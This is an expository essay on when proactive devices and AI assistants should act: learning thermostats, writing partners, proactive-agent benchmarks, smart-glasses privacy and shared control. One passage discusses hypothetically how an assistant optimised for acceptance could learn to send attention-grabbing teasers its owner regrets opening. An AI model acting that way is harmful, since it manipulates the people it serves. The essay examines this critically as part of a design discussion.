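Some instructions can't become preset rules because they ask for judgement. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when they can give such instructions freely. For a week, 16 employees of a large software company used a text editor with AI "partners" they designed themselves. Each partner had a role, such as finding evidence, and a timing in two parts.

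The writer first chose *triggers*: a pause in typing (five seconds by default), the end of a sentence, or a text selection. The writer then described in plain language when the partner would be useful. One partner was to improve the style "when my language is too casual". Another suggested a character's thoughts "when it would be helpful to know what the protagonist is thinking". At each trigger, a language model read the draft, the writer's goal and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes, and chose at most two partners to step in. A small tag then appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it.

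The participants created 54 partners and gave 31 of them all three triggers. They used the triggers to tell the system when to look and the descriptions to tell it what to look for. This division is sensible because writers who pause may be thinking hard, like the idle programmers in Pu and colleagues' study.

The two descriptions quoted above differ greatly in how much they leave the device to judge. A model can find casual language in the draft, but "when it would be helpful" requires the device to estimate for itself whether help is wanted. About two-thirds of the partners had descriptions that mentioned a need the writer might have. Plain language can express almost any preference, including one that gives the device hardly any guidance.

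The partners stepped in 1,100 times over 66 sessions, or about once a minute. Writers ignored 58 per cent of the tags overall. They ignored 64 per cent of those that appeared after a pause, 56 per cent at the end of a sentence and 35 per cent after they had selected text, which is closer to a request. Writers saw a suggestion only after clicking on its tag, so the ignored tags can't be used to judge the quality of the advice. An ignored tag was not always a serious false alarm either, since participants said it was easy to keep typing and rated the partners' timeliness at 7.9 out of 10 on average.

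The system also missed some opportunities. One participant recalled thinking, "Oh, come on. That was a good time for one to like pop in." The study didn't test a version without the written descriptions, so it can't show how much they improved the timing.

### Do people know what they want in advance?

All these methods assume that people know beforehand when they will want a device to act. Critics argue that people learn this only by living with the device. To write a good instruction, someone has to foresee both the situation and their own reaction to it. With a new kind of device they have no experience of either, so the instruction will leave out cases that turn out to matter. On this view, asking people to fill in more settings at the start is mostly a waste of their time.

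There is some evidence that people find it hard to know their preferences in advance. For *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs*, Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues (2021) followed families over six weeks. Even with extensive help, the families had trouble identifying anything they needed to automate, apart from social needs, which came up in every family. Selland apparently accepted Workout Buddy during set-up, but knew he disliked it as soon as he heard it. Zhang, Davis and colleagues call planning of this kind "necessarily imperfect", because writers may not know which partners will be useful until they are writing.

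But the families may have had difficulty because they had little worth automating. Even after six weeks of use, they had found few preferences. It is also unclear why people used 35 of the 54 writing partners for only one session each. Some may have been disappointing, but others may have suited only one task, since a partner made for a short story would not help with a technical report.

Other evidence suggests that people know a fair amount about their preferences. The 71 device owners could say what should always or never happen in their homes. However, they were imagining many of the devices, and nobody checked whether they would have liked the results. Some of the writers designed partners around their own habits. One said, "I knew myself well enough to know what potential blockers I would have".

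The vacuum task is the best reason to doubt that the main problem is people not knowing what they want. The researchers told participants exactly what to achieve, so nobody had to work out a preference, yet over 95 per cent of those writing rules failed to cover both cases. Many errors that look like people not knowing their own wishes may be errors in expressing them, which better tools can reduce, as the property interface did.

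The critics are more convincing about some preferences than others. People can say in advance that the thermostat should never go above 75 degrees or that the stove should be off when nobody is home. Such limits don't depend much on their mood at the time. It is much harder for them to say which local news will seem important next month, or at which pauses in writing an essay they will want advice. People can usually judge these only case by case.

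Even then, an instruction can be a useful first draft. The writers' satisfaction rose by about a third of a point out of 10 with each session, perhaps because they were learning what to ask for, or perhaps because they were getting used to the software. Zhang, Davis and colleagues propose that writers preview a partner on a sample passage before using it, and that the system suggest changes when writers keep ignoring a partner. A household device could offer a similar preview using last week's sensor records. The owner who wrote the rain rule would see that one version turned on the heater three times on Thursday and the other not at all, and could choose between them without knowing the difference between events and states.

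## Learning preferences from behaviour

A device can learn when to act from what its owner does, such as turning up the heat, dismissing a suggestion or switching a lamp back on. The owner doesn't have to write instructions, or even be able to say in advance when the device should act. But the device has to infer what the behaviour meant, and several explanations often fit.

### The Adaptive House

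In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Mozer built a learning system called ACHE into his home near Boulder, Colorado. *The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes how it controlled the lights, fans, heating and hot water. Sensors in every room recorded light, temperature, sound and movement. Nobody had to program a schedule; people used the switches and thermostat as usual, and ACHE treated each manual change as a sign that it had chosen badly.

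ACHE could have learned simply to copy the settings people chose, but then it would have ignored the energy bill. Mozer had it minimise the sum of two costs, averaged over a long period:

$$J=\mathrm{E}\left[\lim_{\kappa\to\infty}\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+\kappa}\big(d(x_t)+e(u_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the house at time $t$, $u_t$ is what ACHE does, $e$ is the energy cost, and $d$ is a discomfort cost, which arises when somebody overrides ACHE. Adding the two costs requires a price for discomfort in dollars. Mozer explored setting this price either by estimating the work people would lose by being uncomfortable, or by adjusting it over several months according to what they were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

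Mozer illustrates the method with the lights. The first time someone enters a room, ACHE leaves the light off. If the person turns it on, ACHE learns that the discomfort of darkness outweighs the cost of electricity, and next time it chooses the dimmest setting. Each time the person turns the light up, ACHE starts brighter on the next visit, so it needs only three or four visits to find an acceptable level. It also occasionally tries a dimmer light than its current best setting, and eventually adopts it if nobody objects. ACHE would therefore count someone as satisfied even if they were reading in poor light only to avoid getting up.

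In *The Neurothermostat*, Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier tested a heating controller in simulation. Every ten minutes, the controller estimated how likely the occupant was to be at home over the next two hours. It then compared possible sequences of switching the furnace on and off, and carried out the first step of the cheapest one. To price discomfort, they assumed that a day in a house 5°C too cold would cost someone one to three hours of work, at $28 an hour. At the low end of that range, an hour spent 3°C below the preferred temperature costs 19 cents, while running the furnace for an hour costs 71 cents.

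| Heating policy | Daily cost, low price on discomfort | Daily cost, high price on discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Learning controller | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Same temperature all day | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Heat fully only when someone is home | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Fixed schedule based on average work hours | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The learning controller was about 10 per cent cheaper than the best alternative at either price. Even irregular lives contain patterns, although people often told the researchers that theirs were too irregular to predict. Somebody out at 3 am, for instance, will probably still be out at 4.

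The simulation used real records of one resident's comings and goings, but it assumed constant weather and a fixed preferred temperature. It also calculated discomfort from the temperature, not from overrides. The savings therefore came from predicting when the resident would be home, and they are not evidence that a house can learn people's preferences from their overrides. For the lights, Mozer gives only the sample scenario.

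### What people thought the Nest was learning

The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in October 2011 for $249, brought this kind of learning to ordinary homes. It built a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes people made, and it could turn itself down after about two hours without movement. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks.

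Many of these people had expected the thermostat to work out an ideal schedule that would keep them comfortable and save energy. Several concluded that it merely memorised their adjustments. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the thermostat treated this as a new daily habit. "I feel like I've lost control over it", he said, and he was thinking of removing it. Another owner complained of the opposite, calling the thermostat "arrogant" because it changed a temperature the owner had deliberately set for the evening.

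People got no explanation of what the thermostat was learning, so they formed their own theories. One man's thermostat registered him as out while he was working at home, and the house warmed to about 80 degrees. He turned absence detection off, but still walked past the sensor every hour for the next six hours to make sure it registered him. Another man thought he had trained his thermostat to stop detecting absences by telling it too often that he was still at home. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in the wrong place.

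Some people changed their behaviour to produce better training data. One man played with his new thermostat constantly in the first week and got a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and from then on made no more than three adjustments a day. Much later, he deleted the temporary changes the thermostat had memorised. It then stopped updating the schedule, which he assumed was his own fault.

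Yang and Newman write that more than half of the participants found that the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, but they list only nine such people and eight who thought the learning worked badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours. Nearly all the main users were men with a strong interest in technology, so other households might have been less patient. Most participants still liked the Nest, largely because it looked good and they could control it from their phones.

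Yang and Newman doubt that more sensors would solve the problem, because some events are too rare to form a pattern. They suggest *exception flagging*, in which the device learns from behaviour by default but people can tell it to ignore a particular change. A "just this once" button would have helped the man with the visiting daughter. But Yang and Newman concede that people don't always know at the time whether a change is an exception.

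### Why behaviour is ambiguous

Most implicit feedback has more than one plausible explanation. When the daughter visited, the thermostat recorded exactly what her father did, but his action could have reflected either a lasting preference or a temporary one.

| What the owner does | Obvious explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a suggestion | Didn't want it | Didn't see it, or was busy and would have liked it later |
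| Accepts a suggestion | Wanted it | Found refusing more trouble, or left the default in place |
| Undoes an action | Never wants it | Didn't want it today, or someone else undid it |
| Leaves a setting alone | Is satisfied | Hasn't noticed it, or has given up |

A device that treats every ignored suggestion as a rejection can badly underestimate how many suggestions its owner wants. Suppose an assistant sends 100 suggestions, 50 of which its owner would welcome. The owner sees only 60 per cent of the suggestions, including 30 of the welcome ones, and is too busy to respond to 6 of those 30. They accept the other 24 and ignore the remaining 76 suggestions, about a third of which were welcome. The device would estimate that the owner wants 24 per cent of its suggestions, less than half the true share.

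Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes an updated program that also used inaction as evidence, taking a lack of adjustments to mean that users were satisfied with the current temperature. This is often reasonable, since people who are too cold usually turn up the heat. But in Yang and Newman's study, users who disliked the learned schedules generally left the learning function on and corrected the results by hand, so a company that only counted how many people had switched the feature off would have considered them satisfied.

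A device's own actions also change the behaviour it learns from. Nest Labs tested the new program on past records from thermostats whose owners had turned off automatic scheduling soon after installing them. The company chose these records because the owners' adjustments were more likely to reflect what they wanted and less likely to be reactions to a learned schedule. In early trials, people who started with a ready-made schedule tended to overcorrect it and wasted more energy than those who started with none.

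Nest Labs then told everyone in a six-week trial that they were getting the new program, but gave half of them the old one. People with the new program adjusted the temperature 8 per cent less often and edited their schedules 31 per cent less often. A loss of interest over time can't easily explain these differences, because it would have affected both groups. The company doesn't report how many people took part, so the difference in adjustments could be due to chance.

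The trial also showed that asking people what they prefer can be unreliable. In a survey afterwards, 46 per cent of those with the new program said they preferred it to the one they had before. Of those who still had the old program without knowing it, 36 per cent also said they preferred their current program to the earlier one.

### How a device can drift into silence

A device rarely gets feedback when it doesn't act, so most of its data are about false alarms rather than missed chances to act. This can lead it to stop acting even if its owner likes what it does.

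Suppose an assistant makes one suggestion a day, and its owner wants half of them. The assistant initially estimates that the owner wants 60 per cent, and it keeps making suggestions while its estimate is above 1/3, the threshold from the earlier example. It learns only from rejections, each of which lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value. The sixth rejection, which comes after 12 days on average, lowers the estimate to 32 per cent, so the assistant stops. It then gets no more feedback, and over the rest of the year it fails to make about 176 suggestions that its owner would have wanted. If the owner had wanted nine suggestions in ten, the assistant would still have stopped after about 60 days.

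Learning from acceptances as well helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the assistant estimates the chance that a suggestion is wanted as

$$\frac{\text{accepted}+1}{\text{offered}+2}.$$

The assistant's estimate of the owner's acceptance rate starts at 1/2, the correct value for this owner, and the assistant stops for good if the estimate falls below 1/3. One assistant in four gets two rejections at the start, which lower the estimate to 1/4. Others stop after an unlucky run later. In total, about 38 per cent of these assistants eventually stop, although all of them should continue.

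An assistant that overestimates how often its owner wants suggestions tends to correct the mistake, because it keeps making them and the rejections lower its estimate. If it underestimates, it never makes the extra suggestions whose acceptance could raise the estimate.

One remedy is to keep trying now and then, as ACHE did when it tried dimmer lights. After its estimate fell below the threshold, an assistant could limit the annoyance to one suggestion a week and still be able to recover from an unlucky start. Companies can also randomly vary when a device acts, which helps them test it. These experiments are harder to justify when a mistake is serious. A dim light is a minor nuisance, but few people would want a device to experiment with emergency calls.

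### A judge trained on people's decisions

Researchers can get evidence about misses by showing people a record of what happened and asking whether help was needed. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Proactive Agent*. They recorded people's computer activity, including what they typed and which web pages they visited, then used GPT-4o to generate thousands of similar events. Several language models suggested ways to help at each event, and three annotators accepted or rejected each suggestion or indicated that the person needed no help. Fu and colleagues later used the resulting collection of events, ProactiveBench, to test PRISM.

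Lu and colleagues gave an assistant a score of 1 if the person accepted its suggestion or if it stayed silent when no help was needed, and 0 otherwise. The objective was to maximise the average score, so a miss counted as much as a false alarm. If people accept help exactly when they need it, the best policy is therefore to make a suggestion when the probability that the person needs help is above 50 per cent, whatever the suggestion is about.

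They trained a small language model on 1,640 of the annotated cases to act as a judge, and tested it on another 120. Its *F1 score* was 91.8 per cent. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, here with people's acceptances as the correct answers. The judge agreed with the annotators whenever an assistant had made a suggestion. It did less well when the assistant had stayed silent, and recognised only 80 per cent of the misses. GPT-4o was a poor judge because it accepted almost everything.

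The judge then evaluated assistants on 233 real events. The models are from 2024 and out of date, but the pattern is still useful.

| Assistant | Recall | False alarms, as a share of suggestions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B before training | 98% | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen2-7B after training | 100% | 50% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 52% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, after feedback from the judge | 57% | 45% | 56% |

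The trained model's F1 score of 66.47 per cent was the highest in the main comparison, but only about 2 percentage points above GPT-4o's. A model that makes a suggestion at nearly every event will have a recall close to 100 per cent, so it can get a respectable F1 score despite many false alarms. Half of the trained model's suggestions were unwanted. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that even their trained models tended to offer as much help as possible.

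Lu and colleagues also let the judge comment on an assistant's draft suggestion before the assistant made its final decision. With this feedback, GPT-4o raised somewhat fewer false alarms, but its recall dropped from 98 to 57 per cent. The researchers observed that models stayed silent once they received feedback. The mechanism differs from the gradual drift in the example above, but here too, criticism of suggestions made the assistant quieter without making it much better at recognising when to speak.

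Later work has mostly tried to reduce false alarms. PRISM roughly halved the false alarm rate on the same events, although a different set of judges assessed it. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, use an objective closer to Horvitz's, which rewards useful help and subtracts a penalty for interrupting:

$$R_{\text{help}}-\lambda\,C_{\text{intr}}.$$

A higher $\lambda$ makes the assistant quieter. The model, IntentFlow, chooses at each step between silence, quick help and a slower answer that draws on its memory of the user. It was tested on a new benchmark built from real data, where many language models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both. Training on the task improved this balance considerably.

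### Learning from complaints and screens

A complaint in words is much less ambiguous than a dismissed notification. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses that records each action it takes, the situation and what the user said about the action. A language model turns these records into written preferences, for example that a user doesn't want schedule reminders at a certain campus bus stop, or wants only short notifications about the current task while working. New preferences replace older ones that conflict with them, and the assistant retrieves only those that fit the current kind of situation. These preferences resemble the explicit rules people write in advance, but the assistant writes them and a model still has to judge how to apply them.

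If the assistant ties each complaint to the place where it was made, it is less likely to gradually stop giving reminders altogether, because a complaint at the bus stop needn't stop reminders in the library. But the place may not have been the reason for the complaint. The user may have objected to a reminder at the bus stop because they were talking to a friend. A reminder there on another day might be welcome, but the assistant would withhold it and probably never find out.

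To test the system, 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities. They reviewed their recordings and marked when they would have accepted help, so the researchers could count misses as well as false alarms. Without any information about preferences, ProAgent missed more of the moments when people wanted help, and its F1 score fell by 15.1 per cent. This comparison removed both the preferences that people wrote themselves and those that the system inferred, so it doesn't show how much the complaints contributed. In another comparison, removing the filter for repeated or badly timed suggestions almost doubled the number of reminders, which anyone wearing the glasses would surely have noticed, but hardly changed F1.

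A device can also learn from what people do when they aren't reacting to it. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes screenshots and turns them into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system can record with full confidence that the friend has invited the user. It might add, with a confidence of 0.4, that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. The system revises these statements as new evidence arrives, and the user can edit or delete them.

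This could help with misses. If the system doesn't mention the suit and the user later spends an evening searching for one, the search is evidence that the user needed help. An ordinary assistant that sees only reactions to its own suggestions would not get this evidence. However, the system has to monitor the screen continuously.

Eighteen people checked statements that the system had inferred from their email. They rated 76 per cent of the statements accurate, including all of those to which the system assigned the highest confidence. Five people then used Gumbo, an assistant based on the system, for five days, and two asked to keep it. The accuracy figures are encouraging, but they concern facts about the user. Knowing that someone is going to a wedding doesn't show whether they want advice about clothes. Shaikh and colleagues also report that some of the statements were too candid.

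### Does acceptance show what people want?

The argument for learning from which suggestions people accept is that choices are better evidence of preferences than opinions are. People often can't predict which suggestions they will like, and the Nest survey shows that they can misjudge even what they have already used. Accepting a suggestion also takes some time or money, whereas saying you like it takes neither. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*. The inference works best when people understand what they are choosing, can easily refuse, and don't regret the result.

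Critics reply that a product that learns to maximise acceptance may learn to capture attention instead. Suppose an assistant can send its owner one of two messages every evening. The owner opens a plain summary of the day's news 30 times in 100, and is glad to have read it 27 of those times. The owner opens a teaser ("You won't want to miss this") 60 times in 100, but is glad only 15 of those times. An assistant that learns from openings will choose the teaser because it is opened twice as often, even though the owner later judges the summary to be much better.

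A measure of acceptance can reward the wrong thing even when there is no intention to manipulate people. When Lu and colleagues let GPT-4o offer up to three suggestions at once, its false alarm rate fell from 52 to 36 per cent, because one acceptable suggestion was enough to count as a success. But people would have had up to three suggestions to read instead of one.

An assistant that messages people first has more opportunity to exploit this than one that waits for a question, because it chooses when to send messages, how to word them and how often to try. Studies of such assistants don't show how common the problem is. In ProactiveBench, the assistant responds to recorded events, so it can't change anyone's habits. Gumbo's trial had only five users and lasted five days. The objection is a good reason not to optimise for acceptance alone, but it doesn't show that today's assistants already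 manipulate their owners.

Subtracting a penalty for interruptions, as Xie and colleagues do, would discourage some unwanted messages, but it would do less to discourage a teaser that people willingly open and regret ten minutes later. Learning from overrides, as ACHE did, avoids rewarding a device for getting attention, since ACHE received no reward when somebody touched a switch. But this method would favour a thermostat with a dial so awkward that people stopped using it.

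What a person wants in the moment can conflict with what they want overall. One Nest owner kept an iPad by his bed so that he could "crank up the heat" if he woke up freezing. Many people in the study had hoped to save energy, but a thermostat that learns from such adjustments mostly learns about comfort. Several people said outright that comfort mattered more to them, however, so saving energy was not necessarily their real preference.

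A better approach is to look for *endorsed preferences*, the choices people approve of when they can see the consequences. A device could occasionally ask the next day whether a message had been worth reading. It could also show people the consequences before they choose. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016) studied a system that did this in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* The system, ThermoCoach, learned when people were usually at home, then emailed them their current thermostat schedule and three alternatives, with estimates of how much energy each would save and how it would affect their comfort. People could accept an alternative with a click, edit it first or keep their current schedule.

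Eight of 13 households adopted a new schedule. The group saved 12.4 per cent more energy than households that used the Nest's automatic learning, and 4.7 per cent more than those that programmed their thermostats by hand. The decision to adopt a schedule is better evidence of preference than a thermostat's record of adjustments, because people had seen what they would gain and give up. But the emails also promoted saving energy, which was the researchers' goal, and we can't tell from the energy savings whether people were happier with their new schedules.

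## Whose preferences count when people share a device

At a birthday party, an automatic camera takes a picture of two people dancing. The host, who owns the camera, loves the picture. Her teenage son, one of the dancers, is mortified by it. The other dancer is a guest who called in sick that morning and could lose her job if the picture got around. The camera did what its owner wanted, but for both dancers, taking the picture was a false alarm.

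Because the camera gets its feedback from the host, it may get better at pleasing her without getting better at avoiding what bothers her guests.

The host, her son and the guest each relate differently to the device. The son is a *co-resident*, someone who lives with a device but may not have chosen it. The guest is a *bystander*, someone who merely comes within its reach.

| | Chose the device? | Can change what it does? | Can avoid it? |
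|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes, in the settings | Yes, by switching it off |
| Co-resident | Often not | Only with the owner's help | Not easily |
| Bystander | No | Only by asking | By leaving, if they know it is there |

### Sharing a home

Heating is a common source of conflict because two people in one room can't have different temperatures. Suppose one of them likes 18 degrees and the other 22. A learning thermostat records each change to its dial but not who made it. If the person who likes 18 works from home and makes most of the adjustments, the thermostat will learn to keep the house cool, even though the other person may feel the cold more. Averaging the adjustments might produce 20 degrees, which could suit neither.

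Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner studied 18 people in shared smart homes for *Who's in Control?* (2019). Most of them had introduced the devices themselves. The person who installed the devices had much more influence than anyone else over which ones the household got, how they worked and how problems were fixed. Parents and children negotiated over use of the devices. Co-residents voiced few privacy concerns, but Geeng and Roesner caution that this may reflect whom they recruited.

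In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019), Zeng and Roesner gave seven households an app that could restrict who controlled a device, for example by requiring the person to be at home. It could also notify people of changes others made. Over a month, the households made little use of the restrictions, largely because they trusted each other.

Talking things over probably works well when everyone knows who turned down the heat. It is harder when the thermostat did it unprompted. People can complain to whoever installed the thermostat, but that person may not know why it acted either.

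### People within reach of a camera

Bystanders are rarely consulted. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Tamara Denning and colleagues interviewed 31 people in cafés who had been near someone wearing the glasses. Most were indifferent or negative. Whether they found recording acceptable depended partly on what they were doing at the time, and some wanted the wearer to ask first.

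In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers Using Wearable Cameras* (2014), Roberto Hoyle and colleagues had 36 people wear an automatic camera for a week. The wearers worried about the privacy of people around them but reported almost no objections. A device that learned from complaints would act as if nobody minded. The café interviews suggest that some people mind but don't confront a stranger about it.

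In a January 2026 survey by France's privacy regulator, 67 per cent of respondents considered smart glasses a threat to privacy, according to *Smart glasses*, a leaflet from the Polish regulator, UODO. This general opinion doesn't show how many would object to a friend wearing them at dinner.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that people may become less spontaneous when they suspect someone could be recording them. Making the device better at choosing when to shoot would not remove this burden, because the camera's presence affects people even when the device takes no picture.

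### The dispute over wearables that record all day

Smart glasses have usually recorded only when the wearer pressed a button or gave a command. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* reports that when the city's privacy regulator tested the glasses, the wake phrase worked almost only for the wearer. False activations were rare, though words such as "metamorphosis" could cause them. In 2026 the dispute widened to wearables that act without a command.

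*You Don't Want Smart Glasses That Record Everything You Say* (Pero, 2026) reviews the MemoMind One, a $399 pair of glasses with microphones but no camera. If the wearer turns on a feature called Memory, the glasses record all day and an app summarises the recordings. The recording follows a preset rule, but the software chooses what goes into the summary. One day's summary included what a friend had told Pero about a friend of hers who was seeing a lot of an ex. Neither of the two people being discussed was in the room. The glasses have no light to show that they are recording.

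Meta has been testing prototype glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta's New Smart Glasses Would Record You* (Park, 2026). The wearer could then ask what a colleague had said in a meeting. Meta has not announced a product.

Ordinary smart glasses had already provoked a backlash. BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports privacy lawsuits and restrictions at several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, and describes makers trying pins and pendants as alternatives. Bell's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (2026) found that the backlash was affecting how people wore the glasses and whether they wore them at all. Still, shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 54 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to KSL's *Google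 knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*.

#### What the makers offer

The usual way to alert other people is a light that shows when the camera is recording. In July, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses* (Moon, 2026) reported that Meta will disable the camera if someone tampers with the light. This stops some deliberate abuse, but the Hamburg regulator found that the light was an unreliable signal because its visibility depended on distance and angle. *Smart glasses*, by Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, adds that the light doesn't always show every function in use. If a device records all day, the light shows people that it is recording, but not which moments it will keep.

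A camera that is supposed to choose when to film has to stay uncovered. This makes a sliding cover impractical, even though it would be easier to understand, since anyone can see that a covered lens can't film.

Google's glasses, due on 10 December, have a tamper-resistant light. They remove bystanders' faces from images before sending them to the Gemini assistant, but not from photos and videos that the wearer saves. Google has also explored phone alerts for people near the glasses. Juston Payne, who manages the product, told CNN that such an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because it leaves people wondering what to do next. A privacy advocate in the same article points out that a worker may not want to confront their boss.

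Gangwar (2026) reports in *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* that Meta launched the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which has no camera, in September, along with new models that have one. Leaving out the camera makes secret filming impossible, which no indicator light can do. But a device without a camera can still record sound secretly, as the MemoMind shows.

#### Who is responsible

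EU data protection law applies to a wearer who posts a picture publicly, but not to one who shares it only with family or friends. The European Data Protection Board says manufacturers and app providers can have their own duties, which they can't pass on to the wearer. Responsibility depends on who determines why and how a device processes personal data, so a maker whose software decides when to record seems to bear more responsibility than one that sells an ordinary camera.

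Five EU countries want a joint position on smart glasses, partly because of gaps in bystander protection. Meanwhile, Soares (2026) explains in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that member states support changes that could make it easier to train AI on recordings from the glasses. One proposal would remove the unconditional right to object.

### Consent without a pose

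Posing for a photograph works as consent because the person knows a picture is coming and can turn away, and the photographer can see them and lower the camera. An automatic camera removes much of this knowledge and control. Google's Clips was designed to capture unposed moments, when nobody is signalling consent. It was more likely to photograph familiar faces, but a face being familiar doesn't show that the person consents.

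One reply is that people often accept candid pictures. According to Google Design, a wedding photographer was the closest human equivalent that the designer of the Clips camera could think of. Wedding guests don't pose for every shot, but they know why the photographer is there and can guess who will see the pictures, so they consent to being photographed throughout the event.

A host with an automatic camera could come close to this by telling guests at the door, keeping one room free of cameras and letting people delete pictures before anyone shares them. The photographer's tact is harder to replace. A good photographer stops when somebody starts to cry, but a camera looking for striking moments may take a picture. A camera that chooses its own moments therefore weakens implied consent to each picture. Guests can still consent to being photographed at the event if they know about the camera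 and can opt out without going home, but strangers on a bus have not given that consent.

### When should an agent join a group chat?

Even when nobody has much to lose, people in a group disagree about when they want a device to act. Two experiments from October 2026 measured this disagreement over the timing of helpful information. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PITCH, a test of timing in group chats. In groups of two to four, 89 people held 35 typed conversations about research or about plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 messages that could have helped, such as a price or a clarification. Each member of the group then marked the best point for a message and the range of points they would accept, or said it should not appear.

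Everyone chose the same best point for only 30 per cent of the messages, but for 77 per cent there was at least one point that everyone accepted. The shared range was typically three turns long, compared with six or seven for one person. People who reconsidered after seeing the others' choices kept their original best point 85 per cent of the time, so the disagreement wasn't just carelessness. People tended to agree when somebody had asked a direct question, such as how much a bus fare was, but a suggestion about snacks could fit when food first came up or when the group returned to it much later.

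Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 AI models in 28 configurations. The models read each chat one turn at a time and decided when to post.

| | Matched someone's best point | Within someone's accepted range | Too early for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, turn by turn | 19% | 51% | 46% |
| Outsiders, turn by turn | 24% | 54% | 40% |
| Models, with the whole chat visible | 58% | 93% | Almost never |

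Only 1 per cent of the models' turn-by-turn posts were too late for everyone. Wang and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the justifications for posting concerned the message's relevance, and almost none weighed the value of waiting.

The test also encourages early posts, because the first "yes" is final. If the first acceptable point comes after 25 turns, a model with only a 2.5 per cent chance of posting at each turn will be early 47 per cent of the time. The human outsiders faced the same difficulty and did only a little better. The best model matched a participant's best point 33 per cent of the time, more often than the outsiders did. The participants had judged the timing with hindsight. They had also written the messages to be useful, so PITCH mostly tests when an agent should speak, not whether it should.

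### An agent that raises its hand

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that speaks aloud in video meetings. Jarvis reads a document beforehand and listens for facts that the group misstates or can't remember. It normally waits until it has detected the same problem twice, so that people have a chance to correct themselves. Then it either speaks at the next pause or raises a virtual hand and waits for permission. If nobody gives permission within 60 seconds, it drops the point.

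Twenty-three people took part in 14 sessions. Each session had only one or two of them, plus one of the researchers, who planted errors in the discussion. Ten participants preferred hand-raising, five preferred direct speech and eight said it depended. Hand-raising scored 4.7 and direct speech 3.6 on a five-point scale where higher meant less intrusive.

Every group experienced direct speech first and hand-raising second. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that people may have rated the second version higher because they were used to the agent by then. The order may also have affected the stated preference, and 10 out of 23 is not a majority.

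Waiting for permission also had drawbacks. The median wait was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine points expired before anyone heard them. In ten cases a person stated the fact before Jarvis could, nine of them in the hand-raising parts. Sometimes people read the pending answer off the screen and said it themselves, which may be the least disruptive outcome.

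The researcher leading the session gave the agent permission, so the experiment doesn't show how a group would share that power. Who holds it matters because a correction can help the group but hurt the person who made the mistake. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly. If any member can call on the agent, the person being corrected can't stop the others from using it.

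### Three ways to combine preferences

A designer could let the owner decide, let anyone veto an action, or have the device act only when everyone agrees. If someone gives no answer, the device can still act under the veto rule but not under the agreement rule.

| Rule | If someone other than the owner gives no answer | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The owner decides | It makes no difference | Co-residents and bystanders |
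| Anyone may veto | The device may act | People who don't know about it or don't dare object |
| Everyone must agree | The device stays silent | Anyone who wanted the action |

Letting the owner decide is simple and makes one person clearly responsible. But even a well-meaning person can misjudge what the others will accept. In PITCH, the moment one participant considered best was acceptable to the whole group only 63 per cent of the time, even though the participants had just been talking to each other.

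An owner could try to be fair by counting the burden on others. In Horvitz's rule, let $e$ be that burden, which the others bear whether or not the owner wants the action. The device should then act when

$$p>\frac{c+e}{b+c}.$$

With $b = 10$ and $c = 5$, as before, the threshold is 1/3 if nobody else is affected. A burden on others of $e = 4$ raises it to 3/5, and at 10 or more the device should never act. But if the owner sets $e$, the guest who called in sick is still protected only if the host anticipates how the device might affect them.

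A veto protects her better if she knows about the camera and can object before anyone shares the picture. But it also lets one person deprive everybody else. A man who hates talking devices could silence one that his blind wife relies on. A veto also becomes more likely as the group grows. If each of eight guests would object to one picture in ten, independently of the others, there is a 57 per cent chance that somebody objects to any given picture. In practice the same few people would probably object to many of the same pictures, so fewer would be blocked.

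Requiring everyone's agreement protects even people who don't know about the device, but it also makes the device miss the most chances to act. In PITCH, 23 per cent of the messages had no point at which everyone accepted them, although participants had written them to be helpful. The device also has to find out whether everyone agrees. Asking eight guests before each candid picture would interrupt the party, and the picture would no longer be candid. If the device guessed their answers instead, it would be relying on inferred willingness rather than permission.

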